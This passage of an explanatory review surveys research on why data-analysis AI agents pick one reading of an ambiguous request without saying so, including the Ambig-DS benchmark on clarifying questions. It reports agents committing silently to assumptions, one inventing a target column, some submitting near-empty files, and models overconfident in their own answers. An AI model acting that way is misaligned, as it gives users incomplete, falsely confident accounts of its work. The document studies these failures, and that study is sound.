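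The agents had to determine whether "daily trading volume" had changed, but the instructions didn't define the term. The instructions did define the quoted spread, as the difference between the best ask and the best bid, and all 150 agents found that the spread had fallen.

Much less visible choices can also reverse a result. Many agents measured market efficiency by autocorrelation, which captures how well one price change predicts the next. Those that used its absolute value got a median trend of +1.6% a year, and those that kept its sign got −0.6%. A reader would have to know the code or the formula to see that the agent had made a choice.

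The instructions told the agents to name and justify a measure, and the agents had no user to ask, so this experiment doesn't strictly show agents choosing a reading without saying so. It does show how much can depend on a choice that a shorter report would leave out.

Running the same agent several times may not reveal the choice. Sonnet agents split evenly between dollars and shares, but 80% of Opus agents chose dollars. In a follow-up reported in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave the task to 35 agents built on OpenAI's Codex, and 34 chose shares. A user who judged confidence by how often the Codex runs agreed would have seen almost perfect agreement, although 60% of the Claude agents had chosen dollars.

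Feedback from other agents did not bring the agents into agreement either. After written criticism from AI reviewers, 42% of the Claude agents changed a measure, but the spread of estimates stayed almost the same. Gao and Xiao then showed every agent the five reports that the reviewers had rated highest, which differed in how they measured volume. Of the 90 agents that had used dollars, 78 switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao call this imitation without understanding. A second agent cannot make this choice for the user, because it has no information about which kind of volume the user cares about.

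### Human analysts disagree too

Gao and Xiao took their design from *Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), in which 164 teams of researchers tested six hypotheses on 17 years of trading in a European share-index future. The title is the paper's term for the uncertainty that arises because analysts make different reasonable choices. On market efficiency, the median estimate was a fall of 1.1% a year, and the middle half of the estimates spanned 6.7 percentage points. The median standard error, which measures uncertainty from having only a sample of data, was 2.5 points. The middle half of a normal distribution spans 1.35 standard errors, so sampling alone would give a spread of about 3.4 points, roughly half of what the teams produced. The teams also underestimated how much their results would differ.

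Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, ran GPT-5.2 on the human teams' hypotheses 158 times. The data were confidential, so the model wrote its code from a description of the dataset and the researchers ran the code. The spread of the model's estimates was narrower than the humans' on three hypotheses, the same on one and wider on two. It was 4.2 points for the trend in market efficiency, against 6.7 for the humans, and 4.5 for clients' trading revenue, against 21.4.

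GPT-5.2's range of methods was more clearly narrow. It mostly fitted a straight-line trend to the raw values and rarely removed outliers or the open and close of trading, whereas a fair number of human teams did remove them. All 150 Claude agents in the other experiment also fitted a trend line, whereas 58% of the human teams had averaged relative changes from one period to the next. The Claude agents' instructions asked for an average change per year, which may have pushed them towards a trend line. Even so, both experiments suggest that rerunning a model shows less of the range of defensible answers than asking more analysts would.

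Human analysts also leave decisive choices unmentioned. In their follow-up, Gao and Xiao had agents re-analyse ten published studies from a management journal using alternative analysis choices that a separate agent had judged valid. In one study, the published conclusion held in 58% of analyses that used the original definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used another definition. The ten published texts mostly did not discuss the choices that could most easily overturn their conclusions. Models that learn from research papers may pick up this habit, but Gao and Xiao did not test this in either paper.

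### Failing to notice, and noticing without asking

An agent may not mention that it chose one reading of a question because it never detected another. If that were the main cause, the remedy would be to help it detect the ambiguity. For a question about revenue, for instance, it could be given the company's definitions of its terms or told to list every column that could count as revenue before writing any code.

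Models can find open choices when asked to look for them. Gao and Xiao told one agent to list the analytical decisions in each of the ten published studies and the options for each decision. It listed between 138 and 266 options per study. Another agent checked all 1,857 options and rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. An agent with this ability could still overlook the same choices when a user asks only for a number.

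*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) compared how ten models responded to the same questions under two prompts, one asking them to answer the question and the other asking them to judge whether it was ambiguous. The study used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that human annotators have labelled as ambiguous or unambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has a different answer for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. A separate model, GPT-5 nano, then checked whether each answer contained a clarifying question.

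The table covers six of the ten models. The middle column is 100 minus the model's accuracy on unambiguous questions.

| Model | Judged ambiguous, of 575 ambiguous questions | Judged ambiguous, of 425 unambiguous questions | Asked for clarification on ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |
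| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

Under one prompt, GPT-4.1 recognised that about three quarters of the ambiguous questions were ambiguous, but under the other it asked for clarification on almost none of them. Failure to recognise ambiguity therefore can't fully explain why it rarely asked. This evidence is experimental, since the questions stayed the same and only the task changed.

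The models recognize ambiguity less reliably than the paper's title and the first column suggest. GPT-4.1 also judged about half of the unambiguous questions ambiguous, and Qwen2.5-14B hardly distinguished between the two kinds. When annotators rewrote each ambiguous question into several specific ones, GPT-4.1 still judged 52% of the rewrites ambiguous. Some of these judgments may be correct, because annotators can miss an ambiguity too. But Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked for clarification most often, did so slightly more often when the question was clear (5.4%) than when it was ambiguous (4.9%).

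If the main cause were that agents notice ambiguity but don't ask about it, the remedy would be a rule that makes them ask whenever they judge a question ambiguous, which is what a clarification pre-check does. But under that rule, GPT-4.1 would have interrupted the user on half of the clear questions in these results.

Extra material made the models even less likely to ask for clarification. When Su and Cardie supplied Wikipedia passages with each question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked for clarification on 0.3% of the ambiguous questions, down from 2.3%. GPT-4o recognised 62.4% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, down from 80.3%, though four of the ten models recognised more ambiguity with the passages. Su and Cardie suggest that the passages act as a cue that the question has an answer. A data file might have the same effect, since an agent that finds a column called "gross_revenue" can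 use it to answer a question about revenue.

That last step is a guess, because the study did not involve data files or code. It also prompted the models to answer directly, which discourages questions, and newer models have since replaced all ten. Stoisser and colleagues have checked whether agents noticed a missing target in a prediction task, which is a more direct test for data analysis. Even an agent that notices a problem cannot ask about it if its harness provides no way to reach the user.

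### Scoring that rewards a guess

An agent may also choose a reading without saying so because its training or testing rewarded guessing. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites Kalai and colleagues (2025) for the view that training leads models to predict an answer, even a wrong one, rather than recognise their uncertainty.

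Suppose a test gives one point for the answer in its key and nothing for any other response. If half the users who ask about revenue growth mean gross and half mean net, an agent that assumes one meaning and answers "20%" can expect half a point. An agent that asks "gross or net?" gets nothing, because no one is there to answer. Guessing would still earn a higher average score if the chance of being right were only one in a hundred.

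Penalties for wrong answers change this. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one costs *c* points and declining to answer scores zero, an agent that is right with probability *p* can expect

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

points from answering. This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *c* ÷ (1 + *c*). With a penalty of one point, the agent should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of three points the threshold is 75%.

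If the test only added a penalty for wrong answers, the agent would learn to decline, which doesn't help someone who needs the growth rate. To encourage clarification, the test has to let the agent ask, supply the user's reply and score the final answer. It also has to deduct a little for each question, or the agent would do best by asking about everything. Suppose the deduction is 0.1 points, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and the agent is sure to be right once it has the reply. Asking then earns 0.9 points, which is more than the 0.5 expected from guessing between gross and net, but less than the 0.95 expected from using a default that suits 95% of users.

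Many tests for data-analysis agents give developers who tune for high scores no reason to make an agent ask for clarification. The Data Agent Benchmark counts successful attempts, and Gomm and colleagues found that most of the datasets they examined accept only one answer per question. This argument is about incentives, and it doesn't establish how much of current agents' silence comes from scoring.

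The closest evidence in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues comes from comparing six language models before and after the training, often called instruction tuning, that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, accuracy rose by an average of 3.7 percentage points after this training, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.131. For the smaller Gemma 3 model, ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.384.

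The second stage of training therefore made these models worse at matching confidence to accuracy. But that stage changes many things at once, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rewarding guesses. The comparison also measured confidence in multiple-choice answers, where there was nothing to ask about. The paper cites Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that the reward models used to score responses in this kind of training tend to favour confident responses whether or not they are correct. That finding fits the incentive account more closely, but it also concerns confidence, not clarifying questions.

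Su and Cardie explain their own results in a similar way. They suggest that training rewards responses that human raters find helpful, so models learn to leave out doubts that do not raise the rating. Their experiment shows a gap between judging that a question is ambiguous and asking about it, but it does not vary the training, so their explanation is also untested.

If scoring were the main cause, the organisations that train and test models would have to do most of the fixing. But changing the scoring has limits. The reward that Wang and colleagues used to reduce miscalibration lowered ECE without raising AUROC. A reward for clarifying questions could fail similarly if agents learned to ask the right number of questions but on the wrong tasks.

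### Training to finish the task

Sara Altman and Simon Couch, who work on AI tools at the data-analysis software company Posit, blame a more general tendency to push tasks towards completion. In the description of a conference talk, they argue that developers optimise leading models to do this, even though an analyst often needs to stop when something looks odd.

They think this works well for programming, where it is often clear whether the code works. The model can write tests, run them and use the failures to improve its work. Data analysis usually has no equivalent check. An agent can test its growth formula on a small example, but it cannot write a test for whether the user meant gross revenue.

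Scoring that rewards guessing and a drive to finish would both explain why an agent doesn't ask the user, but a drive to finish would also explain why it skips checks that don't require the user and wouldn't lower its score in a test. In the clinical study of eye treatment, for example, the agent tested a central assumption of its statistical model only after the researchers asked for diagnostic checks.

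This behaviour is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. An agent could also skip a check because nothing in the prompt cued it, as seems to happen with ambiguity in Su and Cardie's experiment. To distinguish between these explanations, a developer would have to train versions of one model with different amounts of reward for finishing tasks, then count how often each stopped to check or ask.

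Altman and Couch have built an evaluation called bluffbench, which tests whether a model can interpret a plot correctly when it conflicts with what the model would expect. They are developing another that tests whether agents point out subtle problems in the data during long sessions. Both are relevant to overconfidence, because a model that describes the trend it expects instead of the one in the plot will sound sure and be wrong. But a failure on either test would not show that training for completion was the cause. A model could fail bluffbench because it reads images poorly, and an agent could fail the second test because it loses track of details in a long session.

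Their account suggests a remedy, which is to adapt how the agent works to the task. Posit's own agent, Posit Assistant, gives shorter responses and asks for more input when the user is exploring a dataset, and acts more independently on coding tasks that have a clear goal. The two kinds of task can be hard to tell apart. The revenue question, for example, looks like a small task with a clear goal until the agent opens the file and finds two columns.

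### More confidence in the model's own answer

The last explanation is that once a model has given an answer, it may be more confident in that answer because it appears to be its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this with the instruction-tuned versions of the same six models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and the same multiple-choice test. Chat models receive conversations in which each piece of text is marked as the user's or the assistant's. For all four options of each question, the researchers placed the option in either the assistant's part or the user's part, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct.

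Confidence was higher in every comparison when the answer was presented as the assistant's own. The average difference was 16 percentage points under P(True), 18 when the model stated a percentage, and 27 when it chose from seven verbal levels ranging from "very low" to "very high". The effect varied widely between models: for stated percentages, it was 35 points for the larger Qwen model and 1.5 for the larger Llama model.

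This is the best-controlled experiment among the evidence for the five explanations, because the answer stayed the same and only its apparent source changed. But the experimenters put each option in the assistant's part of the conversation whether or not the model would have chosen it, so the effect comes only from attributing the answer to the assistant. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model favors conclusions it reached by its own reasoning.

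ECE was also lower when the answer was presented as the user's, by 0.10 to 0.26 on average depending on the method. This gain was easier to achieve than it would be in practice, because three of every four options were wrong. A well-calibrated model would have averaged 25% confidence, so almost anything that lowered excessive confidence would have reduced ECE. The gain does not by itself show that the models became better at identifying wrong answers, which a low-certainty flag requires.

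This bias could explain why an agent doesn't reconsider its reading after producing an answer, but not why it fails to ask beforehand. A data-analysis agent works through many steps, and its earlier decisions usually stay in the conversation as its own text. If it wrote "I will use gross revenue" at step three, it may treat that choice at step six as more certain than if a colleague had suggested it. The experiment used single questions with no code or data, so it doesn't show whether the effect carries over to a long analysis.

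If it does, the remedy is easy to apply and needs no retraining. The harness can present the finished answer as if it came from the user and ask the model how likely the answer is to be right. For an ambiguous question, the request must also include the user's original wording and ask whether 20% is the figure the user wanted, not just whether the calculation is correct.

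## Does one clarifying question before the analysis prevent wrong answers?

Asking the user one question before any modelling helped five data-analysis agents recover between 60% and 89% of the score they had lost because they could not tell which column to predict. The result comes from *Ambig-DS*, in which Stoisser and colleagues at the drug company Novo Nordisk gave each agent a stand-in for the user that always answered truthfully. This is the most direct test so far of asking for clarification first, but it measured only wrong choices and scores, not the agents' confidence.

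### Two ways to make a clear task ambiguous

The agents in this test build predictive models. They receive a task description, a training table that includes the column to predict, and a test table without it. They submit a file of predictions for the test rows, and a program scores it. The tasks come from DSBench and MLE-bench, two benchmarks that reuse contests from the prediction-competition website Kaggle. Stoisser and colleagues kept each original task and made an ambiguous version that the same program could score.

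In 51 tasks, the researchers hid which column the agent should predict. In the bike-rental task, for example, they renamed the hourly count of rentals "val_1" and a decoy column "val_2". They also gave the other columns, such as temperature and humidity, names like "f_04" and "f_06". The column to predict was "val_1" in 31 tasks and "val_2" in the other 20.

Stoisser and colleagues built each decoy from the data in three steps. A decoy made of random numbers would have been easy to spot because no model could predict it.

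1. They took columns only weakly correlated with the real target, put them on a common scale and added them up, which gave one score per row.
2. They sorted the rows by that score and handed out the real target's values in the same order, the smallest value to the lowest-scoring row and so on. The decoy therefore holds exactly the same values as the real target, but on different rows.
3. They added noise until a standard model could predict the decoy about as well as the real target.

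They then tried six ways of picking the real column, some based on statistics and some on a language model's judgment. These were right 49% to 63% of the time. None was clearly better than chance, so an agent has to ask which column is the real one.

Another 61 tasks kept a clear target but omitted the scoring metric. One of these asks whether an aerial photograph contains a cactus. The original description specifies AUROC as the metric, which measures how well the agent's values rank cactus photos above the others. The altered version mentions only "a standard evaluation procedure", so the agent can't tell whether to submit probabilities or yes-or-no labels.

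The choice between probabilities and labels affects the score even if the underlying model is the same. Suppose a model gives three cactus photos probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two empty ones 0.3 and 0.1. Every cactus photo ranks above every empty one, so the AUROC is 1. If the agent rounds these values to labels, the third cactus photo gets a 0, the same as the empty ones. Of the six pairs of a cactus photo and an empty one, the cactus photo now ranks higher in four and ties in two. Ties count as half, so the AUROC drops to 5/6, or about 0.83. The agent would have been right to round if the metric had been the share of correct labels.

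### One question and a strict answer

Each agent attempted the tasks under three conditions. In the full condition, it got the original task. In the ambiguous condition, it got the twin and could not ask questions. In the ask condition, it got the twin and could ask one question before it started modelling.

After exploring the files, the agent writes either one self-contained question of under 50 words or the word "NONE", then stops until the reply arrives. The language model Claude Haiku 4.6 acts as an oracle and writes the reply, using a hidden record of the correct target or metric. It answers only what the agent literally asked, in one or two sentences. For example, it does not reveal which column to predict if the agent asks how to split the data. It answers requests for modelling advice with a fixed refusal.

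For the tasks with two candidate columns, the score is

score = (agent's performance − baseline) ÷ (best known performance − baseline)

with anything below zero counted as zero. A run that fails or runs out of time also scores zero. The share of the loss that asking recovered is then

share recovered = (ask score − ambiguous score) ÷ (full score − ambiguous score)

For GPT-5.4, this is (0.52 − 0.32) ÷ (0.61 − 0.32), or 69%.

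| Model | Full | Ambiguous | Ask | Loss recovered | Wrong target, ambiguous | Wrong target, ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 89% | 43% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 83% | 59% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 73% | 39% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 69% | 63% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 60% | 47% | 18% |

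All five gains were statistically significant, but GPT-5.4 Nano's could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.09, so its 60% is a rough figure. The ambiguity also removed GPT-5.4's advantage over Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 did better when the task was clear, but both scored 0.32 when the target wasn't named.

GPT-5.4 found the intended target in only 27% of its ambiguous runs, below the 50% expected from picking one of the two columns at random. Always choosing "val_1" would have been right in 61%. One possible reason is that the agents did not always pick one of the two columns. In the bike-rental task, Gemini 3 Flash treated "val_1" and "val_2" as rentals by casual and registered customers, two columns in the original Kaggle data, and added them to get a total. It trained a model on this invented target and submitted a valid file. Its score was 0.937 on the original task, 0.692 on the ambiguous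 version, and 0.937 again when it could ask for clarification.

Agents sometimes chose the wrong target even after asking a question. When the instructions simply allowed one question, GPT-5.4 asked one on 94% of the ambiguous target tasks but still chose a wrong target on 24%, so at least 18% of its runs included a question and ended with the wrong column. GPT-5.4 Nano asked every time and chose a wrong target on 18%. These agents may have asked about something else or failed to act on the answer. GPT-5.4's overall score did not fully return to 0.61, falling 0.09 short, and its remaining wrong targets are enough to explain the gap. Those runs averaged 0.15. Had they averaged 0.61, its overall score would have risen by 0.11.

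### Why the missing metric cost less

Hiding the metric lowered scores much less than hiding the target did, so a clarifying question could raise them less. The scores below measure performance relative to the median Kaggle competitor. A near-empty submission is one with no real model behind it, such as a copy of the sample file or the same prediction on every row.

| Model | Full | Ambiguous | Ask | Wrong metric, ambiguous | Wrong metric, ask | Near-empty, ambiguous | Near-empty, ask |
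|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 5% | 0% | 11% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 18% | 0% | 21% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 13% | 3% | 33% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 11% | 0% | 8% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 13% | 0% | 49% | 46% |

Based on these rounded scores, asking a clarifying question recovered 100% of the loss for three models, 83% for GPT-5.4 Nano and 75% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Some losses were as small as 0.04, so a rounding error of 0.01 would change the percentages a lot. The data therefore support only the conclusion that asking recovered most or all of the loss.

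The loss is small partly because a sensible default often works. The agents built a model suited to the intended metric in 38% to 75% of ambiguous runs without being told what it was. A competent analyst can guess that a yes-or-no contest probably requires probabilities, and a model tuned for one metric may do reasonably well on another. An agent has no similar basis for choosing between "val_1" and "val_2".

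The tasks were also so hard that no model scored above 0.31 even with full information, so knowing the metric often helped little. The clearest example is Claude Haiku 4.5. When it could ask, the share of its runs that suited the intended metric rose from 54% to 95%, but its score rose by only 0.03. Suitable runs averaged 0.40 in the ambiguous condition and 0.27 in the ask condition. If the runs that already suited the metric kept their average of 0.40, the new ones averaged about 0.10, no better than Haiku's wrong-metric runs. Stoisser and colleagues attribute the higher average in the ambiguous condition to selection, because agents tended to find the intended reading on easier tasks.

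A single answer could still make a large difference on a particular task. In one task, again scored by AUROC, the agent predicts which requests for a free pizza on an online forum will succeed. With the metric hidden, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted zeros and ones, and its score fell from 0.589 to 0.340. After asking a clarifying question, it submitted probabilities and scored 0.609.

For four of the five models, an answer to the clarifying question hardly changed how often they made near-empty submissions. An agent that copies the sample file has not optimised for any metric, and after being told the right one it still has to build a model. Stoisser and colleagues do not report how often the same agents submitted near-empty files on the original tasks. If the rate was the same there, the hidden metric did not cause the problem and a clarifying question could not have fixed it. But Haiku's rate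 fell from 21% to 5% after the answer, which suggests that ambiguity does contribute for some models.

### Asking every time or hardly ever

These gains came under what Stoisser and colleagues call the permissive policy, which told the agent it could ask one question or write "NONE". Their conservative policy tells the agent to ask only if the prompt and data can't resolve the ambiguity, and warns that it will lose points for needless questions. They tested both policies on the ambiguous tasks, where the agent should ask, and on the original tasks, where it should answer without asking.

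Each cell below gives the percentage of ambiguous tasks on which the agent asked a clarifying question, then the percentage of clear tasks on which it did. A perfect agent would score 100 / 0.

| Model | Target, permissive | Target, conservative | Metric, permissive | Metric, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 / 88 | 96 / 2 | 95 / 95 | 16 / 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 / 100 | 67 / 2 | 100 / 100 | 5 / 5 |
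| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 / 51 | 94 / 0 | 100 / 33 | 70 / 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94 / 65 | 33 / 4 | 100 / 87 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100 / 98 | 51 / 8 | 79 / 87 | 0 / 5 |

Under the permissive policy, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question on every task of every kind, so whether it asked could not be used to tell if information was missing. Few questions on clear tasks identified missing information. On the clear target tasks, Haiku asked about the user's style preferences in 88% of its runs. On the clear metric tasks, Gemini 3 Flash asked for something outside the task, such as guidance on modelling, in 85% of its runs.

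How much this matters depends on how common ambiguity is. Suppose 10 of every 100 tasks have an unclear target. At the rates in the table, GPT-5.4 under the permissive policy would ask about 68 questions, 9 of them on ambiguous tasks, and a user might well learn to ignore them. Under the conservative policy, it would ask about 7 questions, 3 of them on ambiguous tasks, and would guess on the other 7 ambiguous tasks.

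When the metric was hidden, the conservative policy nearly eliminated questions from four of the five models. GPT-5.4 asked about none of the 61 ambiguous metric tasks. The wording of the instruction may be partly responsible. It told agents to ask only when they couldn't otherwise solve the task, and an agent can produce a valid file without knowing the metric, so it could reasonably conclude that it should go ahead. Telling agents to ask when the answer would change what they do might have worked better, but Stoisser and colleagues did not test this.

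They conclude that no model and policy they tried achieves reliable asking in both kinds of task. That is fair for four of the models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro under the conservative policy comes much closer. It asked on 94% of the tasks with an unclear target and 70% of those with a hidden metric, and never asked on a clear task. At least one model can evidently decide when to ask with only a sentence in the prompt, although missing 30% of the hidden-metric tasks is still a lot.

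### Did the agents keep silent?

Stoisser and colleagues describe the wrong choices as silent commitments. To test this description, they had a language model read the record of each ambiguous run and judge separately whether the agent's working notes acknowledged that the task was unclear and how its final answer presented the choice. The results were mixed for the tasks with two candidate columns.

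| Model | Notes state the ambiguity | Notes hint at it | Answer only names the target | Answer invites a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64% | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 46% | 56% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 28% | 65% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 44% | 12% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0% | 52% | 50% | 0% |

For every model except Claude Haiku 4.5, at least half of the final answers named the target the agent had used, so "silent" in its everyday sense is too strong a word for these runs. But only GPT-5.4 ever added that it had made an assumption and that the user could ask for something else, and it did so in just 4% of its answers.

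If the agent answers "Gross revenue grew by 20%", a user who wanted net revenue has a chance of noticing the mismatch. But the user still can't tell from the answer that the file had a second revenue column, or that the agent had to choose between them. The answer is therefore a silent commitment, though a milder one than "Revenue grew by 20%", which also omits which column the agent used.

The audit also offers some evidence on why agents don't ask. Gemini 3 Flash stated the ambiguity in 64% of its notes and carried on, so a failure to notice can't explain most of its wrong choices. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 2%. When the metric was hidden, every model's notes left out the gap in at least 91% of runs, and no final answer invited a change. A prompt that says "ask if you notice something missing" would do little in those cases.

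The agents shouldn't be blamed too much for this, because nobody was available to answer them in the ambiguous condition, and the prompt told them to run the code and produce a file without asking for a list of assumptions. Models disclose even less when answering plain factual questions. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five models 142 questions twice, once in full and once with the subject left out. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe instead referred to "this chief". The models asked for clarification on 34% of the incomplete questions. When they answered, they stated an assumed subject or mentioned the missing context only 6% of the time.

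### How well this carries over to ordinary data work

In real files, column names such as "gross_revenue" and "net_revenue" show what each column contains, and an agent may follow a convention for choosing between them. The names in this test, "val_1" and "val_2", provide no basis for choosing. This makes the task unusually hard for agents that have to guess, but it may also make the ambiguity unusually easy to notice. By contrast, it is harder to notice that a column called "revenue" excludes returns, and an agent may never ask about it.

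The decoys also make choosing the wrong target more damaging than it would usually be. In the typical task, the decoy had almost no correlation with the real target, so a model trained on it was close to useless, and runs that chose a wrong target averaged only 0.13 to 0.17. Gross and net revenue, by contrast, normally move together, so an agent that predicted one instead of the other would often do fairly well. It would not always do so, as the gap between 20% and 3.3% growth shows.

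The oracle is always available, always knows the answer and never misunderstands the question, whereas a manager may be in a meeting or may not know which definition the finance department uses. Stoisser and colleagues therefore treat the recovered score as an upper bound. But a real user might answer a badly aimed question with "I think what you need to know is which column to use", which the oracle's rules forbid. The agent also cannot ask follow-up questions, so a cooperative user who answered them could in principle exceed that score. Separate tests cover longer dialogues and less reliable users.

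They also used Claude models to rewrite the tasks and to act as the oracle, which might have favoured the Claude agent. When they replaced the oracle with GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku's gain on the target tasks fell only from 0.20 to 0.18. The benchmark is small, with each task worth about two percentage points. The five models are no longer the latest, and no one appears to have published a replication on newer ones.

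A more basic limitation is that the ask condition changes two things at once: the agent has to stop and think about what is missing from the data, and it then receives that information. Either could improve the result. On the target tasks, the information must account for much of the gain. An agent can't tell from the file which column is real, so care alone would leave it right about half the time, whereas Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 96%. Thinking before acting could explain a larger part of GPT-5.4's improvement from 27% to 71%, since a more careful agent might at least have stopped inventing targets.

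The two effects are harder to separate for the hidden metrics, because an agent could infer the likely metric from the sample file without any reply. Separating them would take a fourth condition in which the agent goes through the same steps but receives an uninformative answer. If scores still rose, developers could get part of the benefit without interrupting anyone.

### Fewer errors and better confidence

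A data-analysis agent that asks a good question is more likely to be right. Whether it is also less overconfident depends on what happens to its confidence at the same time. In terms of the calibration gap,

change in gap = change in confidence − change in accuracy

Clarification can prevent many errors and still leave an agent more overconfident than before. With clarification, GPT-5.4 chose the intended target 71% of the time, up from 27%. If it had stated 95% confidence in its choice both times, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy would have shrunk from 68 percentage points to 24. But if it had stated 50% confidence before clarification because the request was ambiguous, and 99% afterwards, the gap would have grown from 23 points to 28 even though its accuracy more than doubled.

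Stoisser and colleagues did not ask their agents for confidence scores, so their data can't show which of these is closer to the truth. No published experiment appears to have measured a data-analysis agent's confidence before and after a clarifying answer. The nearest evidence comes from models answering other kinds of questions.

The paired questions of Sadi and colleagues test this indirectly, because the complete version of each question includes the information a clarifying reply would supply. Among the questions the models answered, supplying that information reduced the error rate from 52% to 39%. When the models were still wrong, though, they sounded about as sure. About 27% of wrong answers to incomplete questions contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might", compared with 22% for complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The hedging comparison was exploratory,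 and it measured only wording, which can differ from the confidence a model states as a percentage.

A model may also start out too sure of its answer to an ambiguous question. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares several measures of uncertainty for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model. The model's uncertainty was lower on ambiguous questions than on questions it got wrong, which is consistent with it choosing one interpretation and assessing only that one. If data-analysis agents behave the same way, a reply from the user can't raise their confidence much, and the gap between confidence and accuracy would narrow mainly because their accuracy improves.

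The closest thing to a before-and-after test is a set of guessing games in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Models tried to identify a secret city or object from a growing list of questions and answers, and the researchers measured their confidence in the guess they made at each turn. The researchers also ran a control that the data-analysis experiment lacked, in which they replaced the useful hint with an empty exchange, such as the question "Is this a valid hint?" and the answer "Yes."

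Besides stated confidence, self-consistency and P(True), the researchers tried a new method, P(Sufficient), in which they asked the model whether the information so far was enough to establish that its answer was the only correct one. A model that has correctly guessed the city from two vague clues should score high on P(True) and low on P(Sufficient). The table gives average confidence for Llama 3.1 70B in the city game.

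| Method | Before | After an empty exchange | After a real hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 71.3 | 73.7 | 83.8 |
| Stated confidence after step-by-step reasoning | 78.4 | 78.8 | 88.4 |
| Self-consistency | 52.4 | 53.2 | 72.3 |
| P(True) | 88.2 | 88.1 | 95.2 |
| P(Sufficient) | 14.3 | 3.0 | 27.6 |

This model's confidence mostly followed the information it received. A real hint raised confidence under every method, while an empty exchange lowered it under P(Sufficient) and changed it little under the others. But the model's stated confidence was far too high. Its guesses were right only 19% of the time over the whole game, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 66 points at comparable stages of the dialogue, compared with 5 points for P(Sufficient).

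Other models were less consistent. P(True) for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B rose from 73.6 to 85.4 after an empty exchange, more than it rose after a real hint. For Qwen2.5 72B, a real hint lowered P(Sufficient) from 65.0 to 52.0. Across all models, methods and games, real hints significantly changed confidence in 27 of 40 comparisons, and empty exchanges did so in 18. So even an empty exchange can change a model's confidence, sometimes upwards.

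These are old, open models playing a game with fixed transcripts, and they did not choose the questions themselves, so the effect sizes are not a safe guide to how an agent that writes code would behave. The method is easier to apply to such an agent. After the user replies "net", a developer could ask the agent whether it now has enough information to conclude that 3.3% is the figure the user wanted, and compare its response with the one it gave before the reply. An empty reply as a control would show how much of any change comes from the information.

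A clarifying question can also change the user's confidence, and there is experimental evidence that this can do harm. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock or renting a flat. Half answered two clarifying questions before seeing its recommendation, and the other half saw a recommendation straight away. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement listed on the screen.

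| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Described the fault in a request for changes | 38% | 30% |

The last difference was not statistically significant, but the other three were. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the assistant used people's replies to tailor its recommendations to their preferences, while those who got no questions received a random option. But tailoring can't justify accepting an answer that breaks a stated requirement. Because the researchers planted the same faults in both groups, the experiment measures how people respond to errors that remain after a question, but not how many errors the question prevents.

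People accepted 60% of faulty answers when the fault lay in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it lay elsewhere. In one case, the assistant asked whether the user would install the lock themselves, followed that preference, and recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the deadline was one week. A data-analysis agent could similarly ask "gross or net?", use the net column as requested, and drop some of its rows by mistake. The user's reply would have removed the ambiguity, but the user might then be less likely to check the number.

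## Does clarification still help in a longer dialogue with an imperfect user?

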